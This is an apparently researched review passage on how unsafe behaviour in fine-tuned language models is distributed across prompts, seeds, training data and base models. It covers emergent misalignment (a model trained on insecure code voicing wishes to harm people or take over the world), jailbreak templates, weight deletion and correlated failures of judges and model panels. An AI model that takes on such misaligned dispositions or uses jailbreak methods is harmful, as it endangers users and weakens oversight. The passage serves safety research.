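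In every case, the fine-tuned models fulfilled substantially more of these requests than the model they started from. The gap between seeds was widest for Llama fine-tuned on Dolly for four epochs, where failure rates ranged from 73% to 82%. Even there, the worst of the five seeds can account for at most 22% of the failures, so the failures are spread almost evenly over seeds. They must also be spread over prompts, because at these rates the worst 10% of prompts can account for at most 14% of failures.

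A nine-point gap still matters when comparing safeguards, because a developer who tests a useless safeguard on one seed and the unprotected model on another could see a nine-point improvement. Part of the gap is probably sampling luck. If a single unchanged model with a failure rate near 78% were tested five times, the highest and lowest results could differ by up to about 4.6 points on average. Fraser and colleagues also tested single models five times and found that fine-tuned models generally varied more between tests than the models they started from.

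Temperature and training length had smaller or less consistent effects. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 always increased the average failure rate for Llama, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a team using only one seed might have concluded the opposite. The increase made no visible difference for Mistral. With more epochs, failure rates rose or stayed at their new level.

The content of the data mattered much more. Llama failed far less often when trained on its own answers to the same questions than when trained on the answers in the two collections. Fraser and colleagues conclude that new content, rather than the mechanics of fine-tuning, weakens safety.

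A simpler explanation may be that the starting models had little safety training to lose. The paper calls both instruction-tuned, but the names it gives belong to the versions released without instruction training. If the models were those versions, Dolly and Alpaca may simply have taught them to answer requests of any kind, which their own rambling answers would not have taught them to do.

### When the choice of test reverses the result

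In a follow-up study, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, an overlapping team (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets. These models had clearly been through instruction training beforehand. The team tested the fine-tuned models on 1,840 unsafe requests from four sources, using the automated judge Llama Guard 3 to classify which responses were harmful.

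Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, made it safer on some prompts and less safe on others. Its failure rate fell sharply on SORRY-Bench but rose on BeaverTails-Intent, a set of 500 requests selected for clearly harmful intent. A developer who used only one of these tests would have mistaken a change that depended on the prompts for a change in the whole model.

The judge can also make one fine-tune look much worse than the rest. Qwen-3-8B started with a failure rate of 6.8%. Its most accurate versions had failure rates of 5.7% to 7.1% after training on maths, science reasoning or yes/no questions, but 35.8% after training on ARC, a multiple-choice science test. The ARC version seems to account for 64% of the failures across the four versions.

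However, models trained on ARC learned to answer with a single letter, and some also answered harmful requests this way. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Llama Guard marked many of these answers as unsafe. A reply such as "C" isn't dangerous, so much of the apparent concentration in the ARC version may come from Llama Guard's errors.

The two studies also had different results for longer training. Failure rates measured with Llama Guard mostly rose in the first two epochs and later fell, whereas Fraser's team saw no such decline. The studies used different judges, which may explain the difference. When the newer study applied both judges to Llama-3.2-1B after training on Alpaca, the share of harmful responses fell between the first and fifth epochs while the share of fulfilled requests rose.

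### Fine-tunes that other people have shared

In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) audited fine-tunes published on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. They began with about 2,700 listed descendants of four popular open models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, and cut these to about 1,300 with a keyword filter. They then used a language model to check how well each model's description documented its task, method, dataset and safety. They read the most thorough descriptions and picked a varied set of models by hand, including some that their makers had deliberately made less safe.

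The main audit covered 14 checkpoints from two families: 11 fine-tunes, the two reference models, and the Llama base model from before instruction training. Han and Takahashi scored them on five sets of harmful requests, with 100 as the safest possible score.

The eight Llama checkpoints scored 4.9 points below the reference model on average, but two account for most of that loss. The base model scored 17.5 points lower, which is not evidence about fine-tuning, and a fine-tune called Aegis-SFT-DPO scored 14.2 points lower. The other six lost about 1.25 points on average. In the Qwen family, a coding model called Sushi-Coder lost 13.5 points, and the other three ranged from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 18.5. The model that gained 18.5 points also refused far more harmless requests.

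Two of the 11 fine-tunes lost more than 13 points, and none of the others lost more than six. Reading the models' descriptions would not have revealed which two these were. A version whose maker had tried to remove its refusals lost only 1.9 points, and one called hh_harmful, apparently trained on harmful data, lost 2.7.

The pattern looks concentrated, but "two in 11" isn't an estimate for public fine-tunes in general. Han and Takahashi deliberately mixed different kinds of model, and they acknowledge that their selection favours well-documented ones. They also had only one training run of each model, so nobody knows whether Sushi-Coder's training data would have the same effect with another seed.

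### Emergent misalignment by question

The most closely studied case of a fine-tune going wrong is emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then gave disturbing answers to unrelated questions, including that it wanted to harm people or take over the world. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), about 20% of the model's answers to eight questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of its answers to another 48.

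The researchers fixed the 48 questions in advance but chose the other eight afterwards because the answers were interesting. The 20% rate comes from these eight, where the effect is strongest. If each question had the same number of answers, the rate across all 56 would be 8%, and the eight would account for 36% of the misaligned answers.

The effect is uneven even among the eight questions. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, comparing the model trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code. They scored answers for alignment from 0 to 100%. The gap between the models was 32.1 points on "What is your wish?", 29.9 on a question about ruling the world, and 2.1 on a question about being fed up with one's husband. The two largest gaps make up 62.0 of the 103.1 points across all eight questions, or 60%, whereas an even split would give two questions 25%. These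 are gaps in average scores, so 60% is not strictly the two questions' share of failures, but it shows that the damage depends heavily on the question.

Other tests of the same model show a similar pattern. It scored 23 points worse than its twin on a deception test and 20 points worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. But it refused 98.1% of openly harmful requests, compared with 99.0% for the twin. A developer who tested only refusals would have missed nearly all of the change.

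Some of this unevenness comes from the starting model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the internal activations that each question produced before narrow fine-tuning to predict how harmless the answers would be afterwards. They tested this on 320 questions about harm and 1,414 everyday questions, and the predictions explained 20–50% of the variation between questions. This is a correlation, and the activations may only reveal a question's topic, but it suggests that the questions most likely to get harmful answers can partly be identified before fine-tuning starts.

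### Two seeds per model

Schreiber and Goldstein tested how general the effect is by training 12 open models separately on insecure code and on secure code, mostly with two seeds each. They asked every model to complete 240 sentences, such as "When my existence is threatened, I would", three times each. An AI judge scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The researchers counted a model as misaligned if its insecure-code version scored significantly worse than its secure-code version.

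The table lists the five models that met this standard with at least one seed. For each model, it also gives the last training step, out of 40, at which the model still passed, and how much of the insecure-coding task it had learned by then.

| Model | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed | Last passing step | Task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 | 8 and 8 | 93% and 100% |
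| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | 24 and 12 | 97% and 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 | 28, second seed | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 | 36, second seed | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 | 32, second seed | 100% |

Only two of the 12 models were misaligned with both seeds, three with one seed, and six with neither. The remaining model had no result for the second seed. DeepSeek-V3.1 and its base version together account for about 58% of the positive gaps when we average each model's seeds. Those two models share a pretraining run, so they are closer to one case than to two independent ones.

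Two seeds are too few to show which models are immune. If training on insecure code misaligned a model half the time, the model would fail with both seeds a quarter of the time, with neither a quarter of the time, and with exactly one the other half. At 95% confidence, a model that passes with both seeds could still have a chance of failure as high as 78%, and one that fails with both could have a chance as low as 22%.

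The count of two also depends on the cut-off of p < 0.05. Llama-3.1-70B missed it on the first seed with a p-value of 0.051, although its gap of 0.99 was almost the same as the 1.02 that counted as misalignment in Qwen3-235B.

In all five models in the table, the second seed produced the larger gap. If seeds had no shared effect across models, the same seed would produce the larger gap in all five about one time in 16. This may be a coincidence, or the second seed may have put the training examples in an order that affects every model. Training with more seeds would settle the question, and for the smaller models this would take only modest compute.

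### Stopping training early

Schreiber and Goldstein found that models learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. They therefore recommend early stopping, which means keeping an earlier checkpoint instead of the final one. For each misaligned run, they looked for the latest checkpoint that did not score significantly worse than its secure-code counterpart. By that checkpoint, the model had learned 93% of the task on average, and at least 90% in five of the seven runs.

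The misalignment came late relative to the task but not always late in the run. DeepSeek-V3.1 passed at step 8 of 40 and failed at every later checkpoint. Once the misalignment began, it lasted to the end of the run, so a developer couldn't avoid it by skipping one bad checkpoint.

The stopping point varied between seeds. Qwen3-235B passed until step 24 with one seed but only until step 12 with the other. A developer who applied one run's stopping point to another could release a misaligned model, so each run needs its own tests.

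Passing is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because it means only that the test found no clear difference. With fewer samples, more checkpoints would pass. The final Llama-3.1-70B from the first seed counts as safe by this standard, despite its gap of 0.99. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one under adversarial prompts, which suggests stopping early left some of the problem in place.

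A checkpoint can pass one test and fail another. Training on insecure code made models significantly less truthful in 13 combinations of model and seed, compared with seven for the alignment test. In two of the 13, truthfulness fell when the models had learned 6% of the task or less.

Early stopping worked worst when the training data resembled the test. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became misaligned on the sentence-completion test. On average, the misalignment appeared when a model had learned about 39% of the task, and no model learned 90% of it without becoming misaligned. Some of this misalignment is hardly "emergent", because the test includes questions about human safety and the models had learned to be reckless about human safety.

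Zhang and colleagues found a similar result with risky financial advice. In most of their runs, misalignment grew as the model fitted its training data more closely. They tried several learning-rate schedules, and none produced a clearly better-aligned model that had learned the data equally well.

Companies that sell fine-tuning as a service often don't let customers save intermediate checkpoints. Schreiber and Goldstein instead fine-tuned GPT-4o with the learning rate cut to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the alignment gap and kept 97.7% of the task performance. They did this in only one run, so it is unclear how reliably the method works.

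### The training data matters more than the count of models suggests

The results "two of 12 models" and "all 12 models" come from the same paper, and the main difference between them is the training data. A larger study, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), supports the view that insecure code is a weak trigger for most open models. It covers 104 fine-tunes, made by training eight open models on each of 13 datasets. The models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate that rounds to zero on Betley's eight questions.

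The team also tested eight specific behaviours, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous content, on 3,202 prompts. They removed prompts on the same subject as the training data, so that bad medical advice from a model trained to give it would not count. If a behaviour's rate rises from r to r′, its shift is

(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

so a shift of 0 means no change and 1 means the model now always misbehaves. Insecure code produced a shift of 0.18 in discrimination, even though the eight questions showed nothing.

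Susceptibility varied widely between models. The average shift was 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B, about 0.2 to 0.3 for five others, 0.08 for Gemma-4-31B and almost 0 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral accounts for 31% of the total shift across the eight models, compared with 12.5% under an even split. Part of its shift may reflect lost ability, since it also did worse on ordinary tests. Qwen may have shifted so little because the fine-tuning method changed the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers, which may have given it less influence on Qwen than on the other models.

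Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between model size and susceptibility, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein reported that larger models were more vulnerable. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation depends on models above 200 billion parameters, and the largest model Domingues and colleagues tested has 70 billion. Neither study suggests that small models can be safely fine-tuned on arbitrary data. Domingues and colleagues used only one seed per fine-tune, so their study can't show how much of the variation is due to chance.

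### Removing the weights behind harmful answers

So far the failures have depended on the question, the data, the model and sometimes the seed. They could still have a common origin inside the model. To test for one, researchers have to change something inside the model and see which failures disappear. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, did this by deleting individual weights:

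1. Collect harmful answers from a jailbroken version of the model.
2. For each weight, multiply its value by the rate at which the model's loss changes with that weight. The loss here is low when the model finds the harmful answer likely. A negative product means that setting the weight to zero should make the answer less likely.
3. Do a similar calculation for ordinary tasks, and protect the weights that matter most for them.
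4. Set the remaining high-ranking weights to zero and test the model with jailbreaks.

Deleting the top-ranked 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights sharply reduced harmful answers. In a model with 8 billion parameters, that is 40,000 to 80,000 weights. Deleting a random set of similar size, or the weights next in the ranking, did not have the same effect.

The researchers then located weights using one category of harm and tested the model on another, after removing prompts that fell in both categories. Weights found with requests for malware also helped produce hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped considerably with each other but hardly at all with those for trivia questions.

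This is evidence of a shared cause and not only a shared correlate, because the team intervened on the weights and the behaviour changed. It shows that the weights are necessary for much of the harmful output but, as Orgad and colleagues point out, not that they are the whole mechanism.

The deletions also made the models more cautious in general, and they refused some harmless questions about finance. Greater caution doesn't fully explain the result, because when the team also disabled refusal, the models often produced incoherent text instead of usable harmful answers. The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were dangerous. A little fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored their ability to produce harmful answers, so the knowledge was still there.

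The shared weights seem to come partly from safety training. In the earlier checkpoints of Olmo 3, harmful answers were hard to remove without damaging other skills, unless the model could refuse instead. Removing them became easier once training reached the stage that rewards preferred answers over rejected ones. No controlled experiment separates the effect of safety training from that of more training in general.

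Emergent misalignment depends on a different set of weights. Orgad's team located these weights using a model trained on bad medical advice, extreme sports or risky financial advice, then deleted them from the original model before fine-tuning it. The model still learned the narrow bad behaviour, but its misalignment spread less to other topics. In most cases, deleting weights found with one kind of bad advice also reduced the misalignment caused by another kind. Deleting the weights for harmful requests did not reduce emergent misalignment. Unsafe behaviour therefore seems to come from at least two mechanisms, each shared across many topics.

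### Persona features and vectors

Other researchers have looked for a common cause in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They propose that a language model learns many characters from human writing, and that narrow fine-tuning can strengthen a malicious one. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) split activations into separate features and looked for persona features that had grown stronger in misaligned models.

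A feature that grows along with misalignment could cause it or be another result of the same training. Wang's team used such features to correct misaligned models, which is evidence that the features influence behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the team did not check whether the corrected models could still do the task they were trained on.

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. Researchers can track a vector during training to look for a correlate of the model's behaviour, and can add it to the activations or subtract it to test whether it causes that behaviour.

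The same distinction applies to several other results. Giordani (2025) found that the activations of misaligned models share a direction with those of the base model, which is a correlate. Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) produced broad misalignment by adding a single vector. This shows that one change can be enough, but it doesn't prove that fine-tuning works through the same vector. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) suppressed certain concepts in the activations during fine-tuning, and misalignment fell about tenfold in two models. This is stronger evidence about fine-tuning itself, because they intervened while the misalignment was developing.

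Measurements of a model's internals don't always predict its behaviour either. In the audit of public models, Han and Takahashi measured how far fine-tuning had rotated the internal direction that each model uses for refusals. The rotation was only weakly related to the overall loss in test scores, and Sushi-Coder's direction had hardly rotated.

Two fine-tunes with the same overall level of misalignment often misbehave in different ways, which we would not expect if fine-tuning simply strengthened one malicious character. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tunes with identical scores on Betley's eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the shift in at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. The score on the eight questions explained about 60% of the variation in the eight behaviours. This is consistent with a large common factor, but the training data and the starting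 model must also affect which behaviours get worse.

### Compact causes with widespread effects

Failures can be spread over many prompts even if their cause occupies a tiny part of the model. Suppose all of model B's failures depend on the same 50,000 weights. Deleting those weights would fix the failures on all 1,000 prompts, even though no prompt fails more often than another. Conversely, model A's ten failing prompts might depend on ten unrelated sets of weights and need ten separate repairs. A top share calculated over prompts doesn't measure how widely the causes are spread within the model.

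A shared mechanism does not necessarily produce failures everywhere. Orgad's team found that refusing a request and producing a harmful answer depend on largely separate weights. A harmful request succeeds only if the model fails to refuse it and can also produce the answer. Failures may therefore cluster in a few wordings because only those get past the refusal, even though the model would use much the same weights to answer the request in any wording.

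This would fit the rewording experiments by Angell and colleagues, in which one version of a request could make the model fail more than a million times as often as another. Blocking the wordings that get an unsafe answer leaves the model able to write it, so another wording could still work. Deleting the weights behind that ability also covers wordings nobody has tried, until someone with access to the model fine-tunes the ability back in.

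## What can be separated when models share weights

A comparison of models can reveal only the causes that differ between them. Suppose five post-trained versions of one base model all fail on the same ten prompts and pass the rest. A standard analysis would attribute all the variance to prompts and none to models. Yet the shared base model may have caused every failure, and a different one might have passed on all ten prompts.

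The same problem arises in genetics. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, Lewontin (1974) gave two reasons why genes might account for little of the variation in a trait. The genes may have only a weak effect on it, or they may have a strong effect but be identical in everyone in the population.

Lewontin also argued that we can't divide a single outcome between causes that work together. His example was two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count each man's bricks. But if one of them only prepares mortar for the other, comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick doesn't show who built more of the wall. An unsafe response needs both a prompt and a set of weights, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage of it comes from each. An analysis of variance measures only how much failure rates differ across the prompts and models in the study.

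The measured variation between models therefore depends on the mix of base models in the study. Suppose all descendants of base model X have a failure rate of 5% and all descendants of base model Y a rate of 1%. In a study with equal numbers of each, the standard deviation between models is 2 percentage points. It falls to about 0.9 points if 19 of every 20 models descend from X, and to zero if all of them do, even though X's descendants are equally unsafe in all three studies.

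*Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985) draws a related distinction between the causes of individual cases and the causes of incidence in a population. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, lung cancer would look like a genetic disease in studies comparing individuals, because only inherited susceptibility would differ between the sick and the healthy. Researchers would need a second population that smoked less to detect the effect of smoking.

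Even when a cause varies, its share of the variance can be misleadingly small. Marmot's *Economic and social determinants of disease* gives an example from a study of British civil servants. Age, smoking and employment level together explained only 7% of the variance between individuals in lung cancer deaths, since most smokers did not die of the disease. But 95% of those who died of it were smokers.

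For a language model, the causes of cases explain why one prompt fails and another doesn't, while the causes of incidence explain why the failure rate is 1% and not 0.01%. If every model in a study went through the same safety training, comparing them can't show whether different training would have prevented most of the failures.

### A second pretraining run on the same data

To measure what a base model contributes, researchers need several pretraining runs that differ only by chance, and few such sets exist. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used DataDecide, a public collection from the Allen Institute for AI. It covers 25 data recipes, each a way of choosing and filtering training text. For each recipe, it includes three base models with 1 billion parameters that differ only in their pretraining seed. The team gave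 each of the 75 base models the same safety post-training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, producing 150 models.

They sampled 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 prompts that wrap a harmful request in a jailbreak, about 9.6 million responses in all. WildGuard, an automated judge, labelled each response as a refusal or not. For each model and prompt, they used the share of non-refusals as the failure probability, although a response that isn't a refusal can still be harmless. They then calculated the correlation across prompts between each pair of models' failure probabilities, correcting for sampling noise.

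| What the two models share | Correlation across prompts | Prompts that reliably break one model and also the other | Leads of 10–20 points between attack templates that reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model and data recipe | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

("Reliably" means in at least nine responses out of ten. An attack template is a jailbreak text into which an attacker can insert different requests.)

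Two versions of one base model fail on nearly the same prompts. Pretraining the base model again on the same data changes the pattern noticeably, and changing the data as well makes little further difference. In all 25 data recipes, pairs that shared a base model were the most alike, followed by pairs that shared only the data, then pairs that shared neither. In a repeat of the test on one recipe, the gap between the first two kinds of pair was 0.20 at 150 million parameters and 0.21 at 300 million, compared with 0.17 at 1 billion.

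Models that share only a pretraining seed correlate less strongly than models that share a base model. A pretraining seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Chang and colleagues pretrained one base model twice more from its original seed. The weights already differed after the first training step, because processors don't do the arithmetic exactly the same way each time. By the end of training, the new weights were about 94% as far from the original ones as the weights of a run with a different seed. Models from these same-seed runs correlated at 0.844 on average. On the same data recipe, the figure was 0.814 for different seeds and 0.985 for a shared base model. In two further runs, sharing only the starting weights or only the data order with the original did not detectably raise the correlation.

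Two models have similar weaknesses when they come from the same finished training run, so a developer who keeps the seed but loses the weights can't recreate the model's weaknesses. The pattern of weaknesses is distinctive enough to identify a run. The team matched each of 75 models to the run that produced the other model with the most similar pattern, and all 75 matches were correct. Using only 50 randomly chosen prompts still gave 98% accuracy. Matching models to their data recipes worked for only 24 of 50. These tests covered only models with the same type of post-training, so they don't show that the method would recognise the base model behind an arbitrary commercial product.

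### Runs differ, but most of the pattern is common

The strongest of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was still the strongest in 67% of model pairs after a new post-training seed, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run. A developer who retrains a base model on the same data therefore can't assume that the strongest attack on the old model will also be the strongest on the new one.

That result makes the runs sound more different than they are. If the second model's best template were chosen at random, it would match the first model's about 1% of the time. A small shift can also change which template is best when several are nearly tied, and even two versions of one base model disagreed in a third of pairs. When Chang and colleagues took the tenth of prompts on which one model failed most often, a model from another training run on the same data failed on them only about 7% less often,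 and a model trained on different data failed about 8% less often.

If we treat the contributions as additive, we can use the correlations to roughly divide up the variation between prompts in a typical model. About 78% of it is common to all 150 models, 17% is associated with the pretraining run, 3% with the data recipe and 2% with the post-training seed.

The study can't identify the source of that 78%. Some jailbreaks are probably stronger against any model, and some requests are harder for any model to recognise as harmful. The models also share an architecture and safety training. For three base models, the team replaced the safety data with data from other public sources, and the gap between sharing a base model and sharing only the recipe stayed almost the same (0.178, compared with 0.175). The effect of the run therefore doesn't depend on one safety dataset. Both models in each pair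 still had the same safety data, so this test can't measure how much that data contributes to the common pattern.

For the 1,212 prompts that combine a known template with a known request, Chang and colleagues estimated the general strength of every template and the general difficulty of every request for each model, then subtracted both. This removed part of the common pattern and left each model's response to particular combinations. On these remainders, the gap between sharing a base model and sharing only the data grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Separate runs are therefore similar mostly in which templates and requests are dangerous in general, and much less similar in which combinations will work.

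The data recipe matters more for how often a model fails than for which prompts make it fail. The team averaged each model's results over all the jailbreak prompts, adjusted for the judge's errors, and split the variance among the 150 models into three sources. The data recipe accounted for 49% (95% interval 12–70%), the base model within a recipe for 32% (16–59%), and the post-training seed for 19% (11–37%). These intervals are wide, so the order of the three is uncertain.

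The 49/32/19 split covers only the differences between models. By the judge's count, the average model had a non-refusal rate of 53%, and individual models were typically about five points above or below that. The split does not explain why the average was 53% rather than 5%, which is a question about what Rose called the cause of incidence.

### Limits of the evidence on pretraining runs

The largest models in the study have 1 billion parameters, far fewer than the company models most people use, so the result may not hold for those larger models. It may also not extend to behaviour other than refusal. In earlier work on BERT, an older type of language model, changing the pretraining seed affected answers to ordinary language tasks less than changing the fine-tuning seed did.

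The judge, WildGuard, is a more immediate problem because it often misses refusals when the prompt is a jailbreak. After an audit of its labels, Chang and colleagues adjusted the average failure rate from 52.8% to 27.8%, so nearly half of the apparent failures were probably refusals. If WildGuard misses refusals of the same jailbreaks in every model, the errors make all the models look more alike than they are. It would also make the same errors on near-identical responses from two versions of one base model, which could inflate the measured effect of sharing a base.

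To test for this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand without seeing the judge's labels. Without the noise correction, the gap was 0.156 by their labels and 0.203 by the judge's. The effect therefore seems real, but its size is uncertain because the interval around 0.156 runs from 0.036 to 0.294.

A second automated judge also found the gap, but this is weaker support than it seems because automated judges tend to share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with decision models, a different kind of automated grader, from two vendors. The two kinds tended to make mistakes on the same items. Possible reasons include shared training and an overly literal reading of the instructions, but the data could not separate them.

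### How many independent models a study contains

If a researcher trains one model on each of two data recipes to see which produces safer models, the comparison gives the wrong order 23.4% of the time, according to Chang and colleagues, measured against the averages of all six models per recipe. A single model estimates its recipe's average failure rate with a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, about as large as the typical difference between recipes. With three base models and one post-trained version of each, the standard error falls to 3.44/√3, or 1.99 points.

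Making three versions of the same base model helps much less. The 32% and 19% shares imply that about 63% of the error variance within a recipe comes from the base model and 37% from the post-training seed. Applying this to the 3.44 points gives a standard error of about 3.0 for three versions of one base and 2.7 for a hundred. Extra versions average out the luck of post-training but leave the base model's share of the error where it was. (These figures are approximate, because the shares come from rates adjusted for the judge's errors and the 3.44 points does not.)

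We can express the same result as an effective number of independent models. If n models have errors that correlate at r with each other, their average is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. For versions of one base model, r is 32/(32 + 19), or about 0.63. Three versions are then worth 1.3 independent models and a hundred are worth 1.6. No number of versions can be worth more than 1/r, which is also about 1.6. Running copies of one finished model have identical weights, so a thousand of them count as a single model here, even before they begin to influence one another.

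The right value of r depends on what the researcher wants to generalise to. Three pretraining runs of one recipe count as three independent models if the aim is to estimate that recipe's average. If the aim is to predict the failure rate of models trained on other data, the runs also share error from the recipe. The correlation r is then about 0.49 for two runs of one recipe and 0.81 for two versions of one base, so any number of versions of one base counts as at most 1.2 independent models.

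The figures 0.984 and 0.811 measure whether the same prompts are difficult for two models. Using either as r in these calculations would be a mistake, because r must measure whether the models' overall failure rates tend to be too high or too low together. If one model's failure probability on every prompt were exactly half another's, the two would correlate perfectly across prompts, but their overall failure rates would differ by a factor of two. Using 0.811 would imply that averaging three pretraining runs reduces error only as much as averaging 1.1 independent models, when the error actually falls as it would for three.

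### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Aerospace engineers in the 1980s hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a vote among the programs' outputs. The plan assumed that the programs would fail independently. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out when that assumption holds.

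Let θ(x) be the share of all the versions programmers might write that would fail on input x, and let m be its average over inputs. If we pick two versions at random, the chance that both fail on input x is θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

chance that both fail = m² + variance of θ(x)

If two versions failed independently, each with probability m, they would fail together with probability m². In any realistic case, some inputs are more difficult than others, so two versions will fail together more often than this, even if their developers never communicate.

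The table applies this to three populations of language models, each with an average failure rate of 1%. The last column assumes that the system fails when at least two of three randomly chosen models fail.

| How failures fall on prompts | One model fails | Two models both fail | Majority of three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt breaks 1% of models | 1% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| A tenth of prompts each break 10% of models | 1% | 0.1% | 0.28% |
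| 1% of prompts break every model | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A second model catches 99 of every 100 failures by the first if failures are spread evenly across prompts, but none if they are concentrated on prompts where every model fails.

θ(x) is an average over models, so it differs from the per-prompt failure probability of one model. Imagine a large population of models that each always fail on ten prompts out of 1,000, with a different random ten for each model. Every one of them is as concentrated as model A. But each prompt breaks only 1% of the models, so the population belongs in the first row of the table and two models will rarely fail together. Knowing that a model's failures are concentrated does not tell a developer whether another model would catch them. For that, we have to know whether the two models share their bad prompts.

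Eckhardt and Lee showed how wrong failure estimates can be when they assume that versions fail independently. In one hypothetical example, about 99% of inputs broke no version and the hardest broke 10% of versions. A majority vote of five versions reduced the failure rate by a factor of about 100, whereas independence predicted a factor of over 100,000. Voting makes things worse on inputs that break more than half of the versions, because a larger panel is more likely to contain a majority that fails. A jailbreak that works on most available models would therefore be more likely to succeed against a panel of them than against a single model.

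### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real programs, but Knight and Leveson supplied some in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately from the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million test cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

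Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when independent failures would have produced about 126. Eight programs failed together on two cases. Counted by pairs of programs, joint failures were about 36 times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently.

The failures were also concentrated in a few programs, and one of the 27 accounted for 51% of them. Discarding that program would have halved the average failure rate, but the remaining programs would still have failed together.

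Some of the shared mistakes were conceptual. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is false in borderline cases when a computer rounds numbers. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways. Programs from both universities had faults in common, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared faults with others.

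The experiment used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, so the factor of ten may not hold for other software. Proponents of using several versions also criticised the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements. The original paper concluded only that using several versions may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it never works.

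Greater differences between versions can make joint failures less likely, but small differences may not be enough. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes to the programmers' working environment would do little to reduce shared faults. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extended Eckhardt and Lee's theory to versions written with deliberately different methods, and found that this lowers the chance of joint failure. The extended model replaces the variance of θ(x) with the covariance between the two methods' patterns of difficulty, which is small if the methods have difficulty with different inputs and can be negative.

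Language models that share a base model are less independent than the students' programs, because they share most of the solution as well as the problem.

### Correlated errors between developers' models

Recent studies suggest that using a second developer's model to check the first does less to avoid shared failures than the number of developers implies. Nearly all of these studies measure wrong answers rather than unsafe behaviour.

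*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The figure was 97% for two related Llama models and 99.87% for a Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection. Agreement that high makes an undisclosed connection plausible, so counting developers may overstate the number of separate base models. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, so this agreement may not fade as models improve.

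In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Fifteen models that were each right only 70% of the time would reach about 95% by majority vote if their errors were independent. But at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so errors common to every model were rare, and the difficulty was in knowing which model to believe.

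Two models can both get a question wrong but give different wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure that combines the probability that both are wrong, given that at least one is, with the probability that they then choose the same wrong answer. Most safety tests record only whether a response was unsafe, so they can measure the first probability but not the second.

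*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough estimates of unknown quantities. Errors by different models correlated at 0.591, so averaging 30 such estimates is equivalent to averaging about 1.65 independent ones. The correlation across questions is the right r to use in the formula here because the average combines several models' answers to the same question. Errors were not detectably more correlated between models from the same family than between other models. The 2025 study found that shared characteristics did increase agreement, so the evidence on how much family matters is mixed.

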